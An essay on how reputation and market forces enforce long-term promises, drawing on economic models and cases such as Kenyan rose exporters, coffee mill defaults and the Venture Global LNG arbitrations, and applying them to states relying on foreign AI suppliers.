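Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will honour its promises if no court enforces them and its managers don't value honesty. In their model, sellers promise high-quality goods, and buyers can check the quality only after they have paid. A seller can therefore deliver the cheapest version at the full price, but only once, because buyers tell one another and nobody pays that seller for high quality again.

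Even if every buyer learns when a seller cheats, this does not keep sellers honest under perfect competition, because a seller whose price only covers its costs loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers expect the cheating and will pay only for the lowest quality. Trade in better goods then collapses, although both sides would have gained from it.

Klein and Leffler's remedy is a higher price. If the price exceeds the cost by a premium in every period, the seller has a stream of profit to lose. The premium plays the part that v, the yearly value of honest dealing, played in the earlier condition for keeping a promise. Turning that condition round gives the smallest premium p that will deter a gain from breach of G:

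p = G·(1 − d) / d

If a seller's discount factor is 0.9, it takes a premium of about 0.33 per period to deter them from breaking a contract for a gain of 3, and about 1.33 for a gain of 12. A less patient seller, with a discount factor of 0.8, would need premiums of 0.75 and 3.

The premium also makes cheating more profitable, because a seller who cheats also collects it and will want to sell as much as possible before buyers find out. Suppose a seller saves 3 on each bad unit and can double its sales while it cheats. The premium needed to deter cheating then rises from 0.33 to 0.75. If the seller could sell ten times as much, no premium would be large enough. Klein and Leffler think such a large expansion is unlikely. At an interest rate of 5%, a high enough price always deters cheating in their model unless the cheat's extra output comes to 20 times what an honest firm would sell.

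In the model, a price above cost attracts competitors, but buyers would distrust a lower price, so the competitors spend money on advertising, impressive premises and other things that lose their value if the firm loses its customers. A premium of 1.33 a year is worth 12 today, so a new seller might spend up to 12 on such things. If it spent the full 12, it would earn only a normal return over its lifetime, but it would lose that investment if it cheated. Advertising can therefore reassure buyers even when it contains no information about the product.

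An investment gives a supplier a reason to keep a contract only if the supplier could not recover it after a breach. A gas export terminal costs billions and cannot be moved, but it can serve a new buyer as well as the old one. Its owner therefore risks losing the investment only if a breach would frighten off most other buyers too. The same is true of a data centre.

Klein and Leffler found the idea of paying extra for trust in Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. But the parties to a contract usually set the price before they know how large the temptation to break it will become. A premium chosen to deter a supplier from breaking the contract for a gain of 3 offers little protection if doing so would later gain the supplier 12.

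### When the market moves too far

In a 1996 article, Klein asked why partners who have dealt honestly for years sometimes turn on each other. Parties to a long-term contract know they cannot provide for everything, so they write down the terms a court could enforce and rely on the value of the relationship for the rest. Klein argued that the written terms and the relationship together hold the parties to the deal only within a limited range of market conditions, which he called the self-enforcing range. Suppliers breach when the market moves outside that range, even if they never planned to cheat and have not become less honest.

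Suppose a supplier has agreed to deliver one unit a year at a fixed price of 10. This includes a premium of 1.33 over the 8.67 it could normally get elsewhere, and the premiums from later years are worth 12 today. If the market price jumps for a single year, the supplier will keep delivering unless the price passes 22, because at 22 the extra 12 it would get by selling elsewhere equals the value of the later premiums it would lose. A longer period of high prices is more likely to make the supplier break the contract, because it could gain by selling elsewhere every year and would have fewer years of premiums to lose.

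| How long the supplier expects the high price to last | Highest market price at which it still delivers |
|---|---|
| One year | 22 |
| Two years | about 15.7 |
| Three years | about 13.6 |
| Indefinitely | 10 |

If the high price is permanent, reputation does not help, because the supplier no longer wants the relationship on the agreed terms. The buyer can keep the supplier only by agreeing to pay more.

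Contract terms can widen the range. If a court would make the supplier pay 4 for failing to deliver, the limit for a one-year jump rises from 22 to 26. Linking the contract price to the market price would move the whole range with the market. The buyer also has a range, because a fall in the market price gives it a reason to break the contract and buy more cheaply elsewhere.

Klein pointed out that written terms also carry a risk. In conditions nobody foresaw, a clause may have effects that neither side intended. One party can then insist on the letter of the contract to extract money from the other, and a court may help it do so.

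In Rotemberg and Saloner's 1986 model of cartels, the temptation to break a promise is greatest during a boom. The members of a cartel promise one another to keep prices high, and no court will enforce that promise either. If ten firms each expect to earn an average of 10 a year, a firm that undercuts the others in an average year could take the whole market and gain 90. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cartel profits it would lose afterwards are also worth 90, so it keeps to the agreed price. In a boom year with profits 50% higher, it would gain 135 by undercutting but still lose only 90, because the following years will probably be average. The cartel's best response is to lower its price during the boom until undercutting is no longer worthwhile.

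In both cartels and long-term supply contracts, the gain from breach depends on today's market, while the future value of the relationship depends on what later years will probably be like. An AI supplier would gain most from diverting computing power during a severe shortage, when its partners would also find it hardest to buy elsewhere. If a boom looks likely to last, however, cartel members can expect higher profits from staying together, while a supplier tied to a fixed price can expect only more years of selling below the market price.

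### Kenyan roses

Courts are of little use to exporters of Kenyan roses. Roses spoil quickly, so if a European wholesaler claims that a shipment arrived in poor condition and refuses to pay, nobody can check the claim afterwards. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, surveyed 74 producers and found that only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer. Fewer than a third of those contracts included anything about volumes, quality or delivery dates.

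The exporters can also sell at the Dutch flower auctions at any time. Auction prices vary with the seasons, while direct buyers pay a fairly steady price all year. An exporter selling to direct buyers therefore earns less than it would at auction whenever auction prices are high, most often around Valentine's Day.

Macchiavello and Morjaria used this to measure what the relationships were worth. Suppose an exporter owes a buyer 1,000 roses at 10 cents each in a week when the auction pays 16 cents. The exporter could gain €60 by selling them at the auction instead. The buyer could gain €100 by taking the roses and not paying. If both keep their word, the relationship must be worth at least €160 to them together. For each relationship, Macchiavello and Morjaria found the week of the season when the roses delivered would have sold for the most at auction, and used that amount as the relationship's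 minimum value. For about 40% of relationships, this was the week of Valentine's Day.

Customs records show 189 active relationships between 56 exporters and 71 buyers. In the season before the violence described below, the average relationship was worth at least 3.8 weeks of its average revenue, and the exporter's share of that value was about 1.6 weeks. These are minimum values, but they suggest that the relationships protected fairly modest sums.

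They then tested whether the parties were trading as much as trust allowed. If so, when auction prices rose unexpectedly, the parties would have to cut the quantity traded in the week of greatest temptation by the same proportion to keep the total temptation unchanged. They estimated that a 10% rise in the auction price went with a fall in quantity of about 9%, close to the predicted 10%, though the true fall could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%. Relationships were no more likely to end in weeks of high auction prices. Exporters and buyers apparently adjusted their dealings so that nobody had a reason to cheat, as the members of Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel did.

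Relationships also became more valuable with age. Macchiavello and Morjaria followed the same relationships over three seasons and found that a 10% increase in past shipments was associated with a value about 6% higher. This growth fits the idea that buyers gradually learn whether an exporter is reliable. If reputation worked purely as a penalty, age should make no difference, because the threat to end the relationship would be as strong in the first year as in the fifth.

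The ethnic violence that followed the disputed presidential election of December 2007 provided a further test, because it hit some of the flower-growing regions and left others untouched. None of the producers surveyed had expected it. Exporters in the affected regions reported that half of their workers were missing, and they could replace only about 5% of those. They could not supply all their buyers, so they had to choose which ones to supply.

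Exporters in the affected regions favored their direct buyers: sales at auction fell by about half, while deliveries to direct buyers fell by only about 16%, although most direct buyers were paying less than the auctions at the time. Some exporters hired extra guards or set up camps for workers who feared attack. After allowing for differences between the firms and their locations, exporters that sold only at auction lost a far larger share of their workers than those that sold only to direct buyers. This suggests that exporters with relationships to protect tried harder to keep their staff.

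Macchiavello and Morjaria compared exporters' deliveries to direct buyers in the week of the violence with normal deliveries in the same relationship. Deliveries held up better in older relationships, up to about 500 past shipments. Beyond that point, they held up less well as relationships aged. The unaffected regions showed no such pattern.

Their explanation combines what the exporter stands to lose with what the buyer has learned about the exporter. A new relationship is worth little, so the exporter makes little effort to save it. In a relationship of middling age, the exporter has more reason to deliver, because there is more to lose and the buyer, still unsure about the exporter, may take a missed delivery as a bad sign. In a very old relationship, the buyer already knows that the exporter is reliable and will excuse a missed delivery as a result of the violence, so the exporter can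 miss one with little harm to its reputation.

Only about a quarter of the 94 relationships in the affected regions were past the turning point, so the evidence for the decline comes from about two dozen cases. On the whole, exporters in the most valuable relationships delivered more reliably. This counts against the alternative explanation that long-standing partners insure each other against bad luck, which would have given those exporters the most leeway to miss deliveries. If the learning explanation is right, a recipient's oldest supplier will not necessarily make the greatest effort for it in a crisis.

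### Coffee mills and unexpected prices

The rose exporters who failed to deliver were mostly short of workers. It is usually harder to tell whether a supplier could not deliver or chose not to. *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, by Blouin and Macchiavello, distinguishes the two using the files of a lender that made 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries over twelve years.

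Before the harvest, a mill signs a contract to deliver coffee to a foreign buyer some months later. A lender advances the mill money based on that contract, and the mill uses it to buy coffee cherries from farmers. The mill then processes the cherries and ships the coffee, and the buyer repays the lender directly. The contracts follow standard forms, but courts and arbitrators usually don't enforce them when a mill defaults.

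About 45% of the contracts set a fixed price at signing. In the others, the price follows the world market, plus or minus an agreed amount. If the world price jumps before delivery, a mill with a fixed-price contract can earn more by selling to another buyer. A mill with an indexed contract doesn't have this reason to break it, because its buyer will pay the higher price.

A price rise that everyone expected would already be reflected in the contract, so only unexpected rises matter. Blouin and Macchiavello compared the market price at delivery with the futures price at signing, which is what traders then agreed to pay for coffee delivered on that later date. If the futures price was 150 and the market price turned out to be 165, the unexpected rise was 10%. Rises of that size increased defaults on fixed-price contracts by almost three percentage points and had no effect on indexed ones.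 That is a large increase, since by the main measure only about 8% of loans overall were affected by defaults.

Higher coffee prices also raise a mill's costs, because farmers demand more for their cherries, so a mill may default because it is unable to deliver. To rule this out, Blouin and Macchiavello looked at deliveries due after the harvest, when the coffee was ready and the mills had already paid the farmers. They compared contracts due in the week before a sudden price rise with those due in the week after. On fixed-price contracts, default was about 12 percentage points more likely after the rise. Inability to deliver is not a plausible explanation for this difference.

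They estimate that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning that the mill could have delivered but chose not to. The figure depends partly on how they identified defaults. The lender's files do not record whether the coffee reached the buyer, so they relied mainly on loans repaid very late or not at all. They repeated the tests with other signs of a broken contract, such as repayment by a buyer other than the original one, and again found that unexpected price rises increased defaults only on fixed-price contracts.

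Mills that defaulted were less likely to get another loan from this lender, especially if they had defaulted after a price surprise. This suggests that the lender and the buyers could roughly tell opportunists from mills in trouble, and punished the opportunists more. But the punishment was not ruinous, since nearly all the defaulters were still in business when Blouin and Macchiavello tracked them down years later, though they no longer borrowed from this lender.

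Blouin and Macchiavello also used a model to estimate how much each mill would lose by breaking its contract. For the median mill, a good relationship with the buyer and the lender was worth 44% of the value of the contract. If that mill could find another buyer at once and still repay its loan, it would have reason to break a fixed-price contract once the market price rose more than 44% above the contract price. The average was much higher, at 158%, because a minority of mills had exceptionally valuable relationships.

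Buyers try to anticipate defaults by offering fixed prices mainly to mills they expect to keep their word and indexing the price for the rest. Strategic defaults therefore occur mostly among the more trusted mills, because the others rarely receive contracts worth breaking. A low default rate may then show only that buyers avoid risky agreements. Avoiding them also reduces output. According to the model, the median mill would produce about 20% more if contracts were perfectly enforceable.

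### Gas from Calcasieu Pass

Roses and coffee are small trades, and their prices seldom rise severalfold. Gas prices did so after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A few weeks later, Calcasieu Pass, a new export plant in Louisiana, loaded its first cargo of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. The plant's owner, Venture Global, had sold LNG to several large energy companies years in advance. Spain's Repsol, for example, had agreed in 2018 to buy a million tonnes a year for 20 years, as Reuters' *Venture Global wins arbitration case brought by Spain’s Repsol* (2026) reported.

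The long-term deliveries were to begin once Venture Global declared the plant commercially operational, which it did only on 15 April 2025. In the three years before that, it sold about 400 cargoes on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price for single shipments, according to Mondaq's *Venture Global v Galp*. Those prices were well above the ones in its long-term contracts. Seven of its customers began arbitration, a private trial before a panel whose ruling courts will normally enforce. They accused Venture Global of delaying the declaration to sell their gas to others.

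Venture Global replied that it had broken no promise, because its obligation to deliver had not yet begun. It said that faulty power equipment had kept the plant from operating properly, and that the contracts allowed it to sell whatever it produced during testing. The company relied on the wording of the start date, which gave it control over when the promise took effect, rather than on the usual plea that an accident had prevented delivery. The dispute resembles Klein's warning about written terms. A clause probably meant to protect the seller from having to deliver before its plant was ready became very valuable when the market price rose.

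Arbitration panels reached opposite conclusions about Venture Global's conduct at the same plant. The panel in BP's case found that Venture Global had failed to declare the start of operations in time and had not acted as a "Reasonable and Prudent Operator" (Smith 2025, *bp wins arbitration dispute against Venture Global LNG*). Three months later, the panel in Repsol's case found that it had met that standard (Oil & Gas Journal, *Venture Global gets arbitrator's nod in Repsol dispute*). National Law Review's *Venture Global Update* describes the state of the disputes after the most recent ruling, in October 2026.

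| Customer | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shell | Lost in August 2025; its later court challenge failed |
| Sinopec | Settled in autumn 2025 |
| BP | Won in October 2025 on whether there was a breach |
| Repsol | Lost in January 2026 |
| Edison | Settled in 2026 in return for extra cargoes |
| Galp | Won in October 2026 on whether there was a breach, with one of three arbitrators dissenting |
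| Orlen | Still pending, with a ruling expected by the end of 2026 |

The contracts are confidential and may differ, so the rulings do not necessarily contradict one another. But even after hearing witnesses and seeing documents, the panels disagreed about whether the company had behaved properly. Other gas buyers had no such evidence, so they could hardly be sure whether the company had breached its contracts or had a difficult start. Reputation works poorly as a penalty when observers cannot agree that a supplier did anything wrong.

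Arbitration was available to all seven customers, so reputation was not acting alone. It may even have been secondary, since the customers could claim money without giving up their contracts. They mostly kept buying. Venture Global had delivered 14 cargoes to BP by the time BP won its case, and 20 to Galp by the time Galp won. *Venture Global and Edison announce Calcasieu Pass arbitration settlement* (Casey, 2026) reports that Edison's settlement included more gas for Italy. The supplier knows that a customer with 20 years of gas at an agreed price would often lose more than the supplier would if the customer walked away.

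It is also not clear that damages will outweigh what the company gained. Its contract with Galp limits its liability to $170 million, and the company expects the hearing on the amount only in 2027 or 2028. BP may recover much more, because the panel in its case reportedly ruled that a $1.6 billion limit did not apply. BP claims at least $3.7 billion and perhaps over $6 billion, according to Reuters' *Venture Global a manqué à ses obligations dans le cadre d'un contrat*. When a contract limits liability, the supplier knows in advance the most that a breach can cost it in damages. If it can gain more than that by selling on the spot market, only the loss of future business can hold it to the contract.

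By January 2026 the company had lost about 62% of its market value since going public a year earlier, which Reuters attributed to the legal disputes and fears of a gas glut. The shares jumped by as much as 17% after the ruling against Repsol. This suggests investors were worried about the damages, but it is weak evidence of whether they expected customers to stay away.

Three years of disputed conduct and two adverse rulings did not shut Venture Global out of long-term contracts. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Venture Global (2026) announced a new 20-year contract to sell ConocoPhillips a million tonnes a year from 2030, and another to sell China Gas half a million tonnes a year. An existing customer increased its 20-year purchases by half a million tonnes. The announcement gives no prices for the new contracts, however, and buyers may have obtained a discount or a stricter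 start date. National Law Review advises buyers to define the start date and the seller's right to sell test cargoes carefully, which they can do only in new contracts.

The company's conduct at its second plant, Plaquemines, is some evidence of whether the disputes changed its behaviour. Venture Global exported 124 cargoes in the third quarter of 2026, of which 37 came from Calcasieu Pass. The other 87 must have come from Plaquemines, which did not begin its long-term deliveries until 31 October. The company was again selling large amounts of gas before those deliveries began, although its contracts may well have permitted this. But it started them when waiting would have been very profitable. It expected fees of $21 to $22 per unit of gas for its few unsold cargoes that year, against an average of $6.46 for those it had already sold. The prospect of more arbitration, concern for future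 customers or the plant's completion could each explain the decision.

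## Does a good record show how a supplier will act when much more is at stake?

Coffee buyers offered fixed prices mainly to mills they trusted, and those were the contracts that mills broke when the market price jumped. The buyers had presumably judged the mills by their conduct at ordinary prices. A state that relies on a foreign AI supplier would face the same difficulty. Even after ten years of good service, it would most want to know what the supplier would do if withholding access became far more valuable than it had been in any of those years.

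### Three types of supplier

Suppose there are three types of supplier, and recipients cannot tell which type they have. A steadfast supplier keeps its word whatever the stake. A calculating supplier keeps its word only while the gain from breaking it is below a limit, such as the 90 calculated earlier for a supplier that earns 10 a year from honest dealing. A careless supplier breaks its word in 20% of ordinary years and always breaks it when the gain is large.

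A recipient gives each type a one-third chance and then sees ten ordinary years without a breach. Steadfast and calculating suppliers would both be certain to produce that record. A careless one would manage it with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, weights each type by how likely it was to produce what the recipient saw:

P(careless, given ten clean years) = 0.107 / (1 + 1 + 0.107) ≈ 5%

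The calculating and steadfast types are now at about 47% each. Ten more clean years would cut the careless type's share to 0.6% and leave the other two at just under 50% each. These two stay equal however long the quiet period lasts, because they behave identically in quiet years. A recipient that began by thinking calculating suppliers six times as common as steadfast ones should still think so after a century of quiet years.

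The record is very useful for predicting ordinary years, since it has cut the estimated chance of a breach in the next one from 6.7% to 1%. In a war scare, when a breach would gain the supplier 300, only the steadfast type would deliver, so the chance of delivery has risen from 33% to 47%. That rise comes entirely from nearly ruling out carelessness.

### Waiting for the right moment

A calculating supplier in this example only reacts to temptations as they arise, but a more cunning one would build trust in order to abuse it later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone deciding whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The agent may be a friend, who shares that person's interests, or an enemy, who gains from misleading them.

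The enemy gives accurate information at first, because a lie on a minor matter would gain it little and end all its influence. Once something important enough comes up, it lies, which Sobel calls cashing in on its reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual result in this line of research as trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy avoids using secret information in order to appear ignorant, which makes the target less guarded.

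An enemy must decide how long to wait. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied the same problem for double agents, cracked codes and other resources that a government may lose by using them. His example is a dice game in which higher rolls are worth more but waiting for one costs money. A player who takes the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for at least a three raises the average to $8.25, the highest possible, while holding out for a six loses $3 on average. The best rule in this kind of model is to let smaller occasions pass and act on the first that reaches a set threshold. A double agent who waits too long may be discovered and become useless (Axelrod, 2014).

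The model also suggests that leaders may be overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large, because an opponent who saves deception for important occasions will be quite predictable the rest of the time.

Some suppliers might exploit trust more than once. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) includes a rule under which a sender reports truthfully until trust reaches an upper threshold, deceives until it falls below a lower one, and then starts again. For example, if the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.4 and trust is at 0.6, the sender is honest if trust has been rising from below 0.4 and deceptive if it has been falling from above 0.8. A recipient could not tell which from the level of trust alone.

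### If every supplier is tempted

There may be no supplier that keeps its promises even when breaking them would be profitable. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) drops the assumption that some suppliers do. In its model, every seller would gain from shirking once a buyer has trusted it, and sellers differ only in how much good service costs them, which buyers cannot see.

A buyer gains b from good service and loses c from bad service, so the buyer should trust a seller who provides good service with probability at least c / (b + c). If b is 1 and c is 3, that is 75%. A seller who could commit in advance would therefore promise good service three times out of four and shirk the rest of the time. Without that ability, a patient seller can still profit from buyers' uncertainty about its costs. In the equilibria Pei constructs, sellers with higher costs use up some of their reputation by shirking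 and can then rebuild it. Even the seller with the lowest cost shirks occasionally while buyers are still learning.

In the equilibria that are best for the seller, all seller types except those with the highest and lowest costs provide good service at the same long-run rate, 75% in this example. Sellers with quite different costs therefore build up much the same record, and a buyer could not tell from it which of them would keep providing good service longest if doing so suddenly became more expensive. Pei's model does not include such an increase, because it keeps each seller's cost fixed.

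For a supply promise, a supplier with a higher limit, say 250 instead of 90, may be more realistic than the steadfast one. The inference from quiet years does not change, because neither supplier has had a reason to break its word.

### Raising the stakes slowly

A recipient can try to make a bad supplier reveal itself early by trusting it with little at first and with more only if it behaves well. Sobel's paper also models this approach, with a lender who makes larger loans over time to a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy.

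A simplified version with two loans shows why loans can't grow quickly. Suppose the first loan is 100 and the enemy's discount factor is 0.9. If the lender will offer 150 after repayment, the enemy prefers to repay the first loan and steal the 150, which is worth 135 to it today. Every borrower then repays the first loan, so the lender learns nothing. If the second loan is only 105, worth 94.5 today, the enemy defaults on the first. The lender then knows that anyone who repays is a friend, so it will want to lend much more than 105, which gives the enemy a reason to repay and wait. The two sides' plans are consistent only when the second loan is about 111, worth about 100 today. The enemy is then indifferent between stealing the first loan and waiting for the second, and it repays some of the time. If the lender initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the borrower is a friend, and an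 enemy repays half the time, one repayment raises that chance to 67%.

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) extended the idea to long partnerships in which the two sides jointly set the stakes and each is unsure of the other. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analysed a case closer to a supply promise, in which one side sets the stakes and only the other, the agent, can betray. If this year's stake is s, the agent gets s by acting honestly, or x times s by betraying, which ends the relationship. Only the agent knows x. With a discount factor of d, endless cooperation at a constant stake is worth s / (1 − d), so an agent whose x exceeds 1 / (1 − d) is a bad type, meaning it will betray sooner or later. With d = 0.9, that means any x above 10.

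If the stake will be s′ next year, a bad type would rather wait a year when

s + d·s′·x > s·x,

which happens when the stake grows by a factor of more than (x − 1) / (d·x). The table gives the fastest steady growth at which a bad type will still betray at once, while little is at stake.

| Value of betrayal, in years of honest benefit (x) | Patient agent (d = 0.9) | Less patient agent (d = 0.8) |
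|---|---|---|
| 12 | about 2% a year | about 15% a year |
| 20 | about 6% a year | about 19% a year |
| 100 | 10% a year | about 24% a year |

If the stakes grow faster than this, the agent behaves well until the stakes stop growing, then betrays. Agents only slightly worse than the good ones are the hardest to expose, because they also enjoy the honest years and lose little by waiting. Patience makes reputation a stronger penalty but also makes it harder to use as a test. Growth of 5% a year is slow enough to expose a patient agent with an x of 20, but at that rate the stakes would take about 51 years to grow twelvefold. For a less patient agent with the same x, the stakes could grow at 18% a year and reach that level in 15 years.

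Hua and Watson also consider the cautious side's temptation to abandon the plan. After several good years it will want to raise the stakes faster, and a bad agent that expects this has more reason to wait before cheating. Hua and Watson therefore consider only plans that the cautious side would not want to change midway. In these plans the relationship still starts small and grows gradually to its full size, and cooperation is possible however small the initial chance that the agent is good. Watson found that the stakes can rise faster when both sides might cheat. This is probably because a cheat who waits may be betrayed first.

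People in experiments do roughly what the theory recommends. *Starting Small*, an experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, let pairs of players divide the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The players learned to make the stakes larger in the second round, but not too much larger, and earned more than when the experimenters imposed the same division.

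Watson notes that countries also usually carry out treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals in phases, because a large concession made at once would be disastrous if the other side cheated. Axelrod recommended designing the phases so that the stakes stay fairly even and breaking the agreement is never especially attractive to either side.

With AI, the recipient may not be able to control how fast the stakes rise. It can limit how many of its ministries use a foreign system, but the supplier's gain from withholding access also depends on how capable the systems have become. If that gain doubled every two years, it would grow by 41% a year, faster than any rate in the table. A supplier that meant to break its promise eventually would then have good reason to wait.

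### What harder years reveal

Most suppliers have been through some moderately hard years, and their conduct then is better evidence than their conduct in quiet years. Suppose the recipient does not know a calculating supplier's limit and thinks 30, 90 and 150 equally likely. After the ten clean years, a shortage makes a breach worth 60, and the supplier delivers anyway. This rules out a careless supplier and a calculating one with a limit of 30. If the supplier also delivered in a later crisis when a breach was worth 120, that would rule out a limit of 90.

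| What the recipient has seen | Steadfast | Calculating | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Ten clean ordinary years | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| Also delivery when a breach would have gained 60 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Also delivery when a breach would have gained 120 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

One hard year at 60 raised the steadfast supplier's share almost as much as ten ordinary years did, because it narrowed the range of temptations that the recipient had never seen tested. This fits Tomz's account of governments that keep paying through a depression.

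But the supplier may know that others are watching. If recipients are about to decide whether to close their own AI programmes, a supplier might give up a gain of 60 to win a much larger opportunity later, as Sobel's enemy would. Good conduct in a hard year is more convincing if the supplier expected no such reward. Even then, the last row shows a 25% probability that the supplier would break its word for 300.

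### Reasons and institutions

Recipients can also ask why a supplier acted as it did. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, point out that a record often shows how frequently someone did something but not when they had good cause. In one of their examples, potential attackers know that a country has fought half the time but not whether it was responding to attacks. That record deters them if the country fights only when attacked, but the same record gives them no reason to hold back if it fights at random.

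Excusable interruptions raise the same problem. Suppose real emergencies occur in one year in ten and price booms in another one in ten. Recipients see only that the supplier has interrupted deliveries about once a decade and blamed an emergency each time. If interrupting gains the supplier 50 in an emergency and 20 in a boom, a supplier limited to one interruption a decade will save it for the emergency, and recipients can believe the excuse. If interrupting in a boom gains it 80, it will interrupt then and invent an emergency. Luo and Wolitzky prove a more general result. A record of how often a patient actor took an action can be enough to judge it by if the actor finds the action relatively more attractive when circumstances justify it. Security excuses fail this condition if a supplier gains most from withholding AI when its partners are merely becoming competitors.

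Announcements give recipients something easier to check. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a patient player that privately learns each period what it can do, announces what it will do, and then acts. Others see the announcement and whether the player kept to it. If they are unsure what the player can do, it can do well by building a record of kept announcements, since an honest player can then announce less when it cannot deliver more. If others know every action is always possible, the player may do badly. One example in the paper is from the early 1990s, when Archibald Cox Jr. broke a promise of high bonuses at the investment bank First Boston and key staff left for its rival Merrill Lynch.

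A recipient can study a supplier's laws and procedures before any crisis to find out who can stop exports, whose consent they need and how long it takes. For example, a single department issued the order that led Anthropic to disable two models, and years of uninterrupted service would not have revealed that one department had this power. Requiring a vote in the legislature would make a sudden breach harder, though legislators might well vote for one if they believed the country was in danger.

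### When the leaders change

Pei assumes that a seller's type never changes. But a state's type may change when its government does, and a leader's intentions can change without an election, for instance once dominance becomes attainable.

In the example with three types, suppose a new government takes over after the ten clean years. The recipient thinks there is an even chance that it is the same type as the old one, because it inherited the same officials and laws. Otherwise each type is again equally likely. The probability that the supplier is careless rises from 5% to 19%, and the probability that it is steadfast falls from 47% to 40%. The change of government wipes out about half of what the recipient learned in ten years, and the loss is greater where policy depends more on the leader than on lasting institutions.

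Leaders sometimes treat a reputation as belonging to the state. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, reports that Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged possible damage to the Soviet Union's reputation as one of the most important objections to leaving the war in Afghanistan, which his predecessors had begun. But the article also describes research by Pfundstein Chamberlain on American crises since the Second World War, which found that the success of a threat did not depend on whether the United States had carried out earlier ones. Both examples concern a reputation for resolve, and foreigners might judge a reputation for delivering fuel or computing services differently.

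Turnover also makes a very long deception less likely. A leader who expects four years in office has little reason to spend twenty building trust for a successor to exploit. The danger is greater towards the end of a leader's term, when a reputation that took several governments to build is still intact and the leader will be gone before most of the consequences of losing it are felt.

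## What does a state lose when it cuts off promised supplies for security reasons?

A state that cuts off a customer loses far more if its other customers, allies and lenders also trust it less. In Cole and Kehoe's model of foreign debt, distrust spreads because an honest government keeps every kind of contract, so breaking one shows that a government isn't honest. Political scientists and lawyers disagree about whether foreigners judge governments this way.

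### One reputation or several

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that an established state has several reputations, because its partners can see that it keeps some agreements more reliably than others. When they wrote, for example, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its bills to NATO. UN staff and NATO officials each planned around how the United States treated their own organization.

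Their explanation, like Klein's account of commercial contracts, is that a party breaks a promise when keeping it becomes more of a burden than it is worth. A breach should therefore worry the state's other partners only if a similar burden could arise in their own agreements and the state values those agreements no more than the one it broke.

Suppose a supplier sells reactor fuel to countries A, B and C, and wheat to country D. It values its dealings with A, B and D at 20 each and those with C at 100. It then comes to fear that A is building a bomb and puts the harm from supplying A at 50, so it cuts A off. B should now worry, because the same fear about B would end its supply too. C can stay fairly calm, because the supplier would have to put the harm above 100 before cutting it off. D can also stay fairly calm, because wheat can't be used to make a bomb.

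The states a supplier values least therefore learn the most from its broken promises. The supplier also risks little by breaking a promise to one of them, because partners it values more will not expect the same treatment. Downs and Jones found it disconcerting that "reputation protects most those who require the least protection".

They also suggest how to tell lost trust from punishment. A partner that fears another breach cuts back the dealings in which a breach would hurt it most, while one that wants to punish acts where it will hurt the offender most. After a fuel cut-off, for example, a government protects itself by finding other fuel and punishes the supplier by putting a tariff on its cars.

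Downs and Jones knew of almost no case in the literature where a breach in one field had damaged a state's reputation in every other. They expected the damage to spread furthest after breaches in trade and security, because a recession or a war changes the burden of many agreements at once. A cut-off for security reasons might therefore worry buyers of quite different goods, if the same threat could lead the supplier to withhold those goods too.

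Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, gave reputation a larger role. He was replying to two legal scholars, Goldsmith and Posner, who had cited Downs and Jones as a reason to doubt that reputation does much to support treaties among many states. Guzman accepted that a state's reputation may differ between fields, though he thought complete separation implausible. He added that separation can strengthen promises in the fields a state cares about. If partners judge a state's reliability in trade by ten trade decisions, one breach makes up a tenth of the record, but it would be only a hundredth if they judged by a hundred decisions of every kind.

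Guzman also explained when a breach changes what others believe. Suppose partners expect a supplier with a good reputation to give up a gain of as much as 90 to keep its word, and one with a bad reputation to give up no more than 30. A supplier with a good reputation loses it by breaking a promise for a gain of 60. Partners learn nothing if it keeps a promise when a breach would have gained it only 10, or breaks one for a gain of 300, because they expected either kind of supplier to do the same. This is bad for recipients, because a supplier loses little reputation by stopping deliveries in a grave security crisis if they all expect it to. Guzman thought that other interests more often overwhelm the incentive to keep agreements in national security than in trade.

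### Evidence from threats and alliances

The best-known doubts about reputation come from studies of threats. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Press studied the 1930s and the Cold War. According to *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), he found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted what their opponents would do from whether those opponents had backed down before. Both thought leaders mainly consider an opponent's power and its interest in the matter at hand.

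Their subject was resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk war, and Mercer's reasoning may lead to the opposite conclusion about supply. In his theory, people attribute unwelcome behaviour to someone's character and welcome behaviour to circumstances. An opponent that backs down has done something welcome, so it doesn't get a reputation for weakness. But cutting off a recipient's fuel is unwelcome, so by the same theory the recipient should blame the supplier's character and give it little credit for earlier years of steady delivery.

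Press's argument carries over more easily, because a recipient may also care more about what the supplier wants now than about its record. *Revisiting Reputation* objects that leaders partly infer a state's interests from its past conduct. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister noted that Britain had repeatedly negotiated over colonial questions instead of fighting, and concluded that Britain did not care enough about the islands to fight for them. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials spoke of Britain's weak interest and had no need to mention the earlier cases. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would therefore miss reputation's role.

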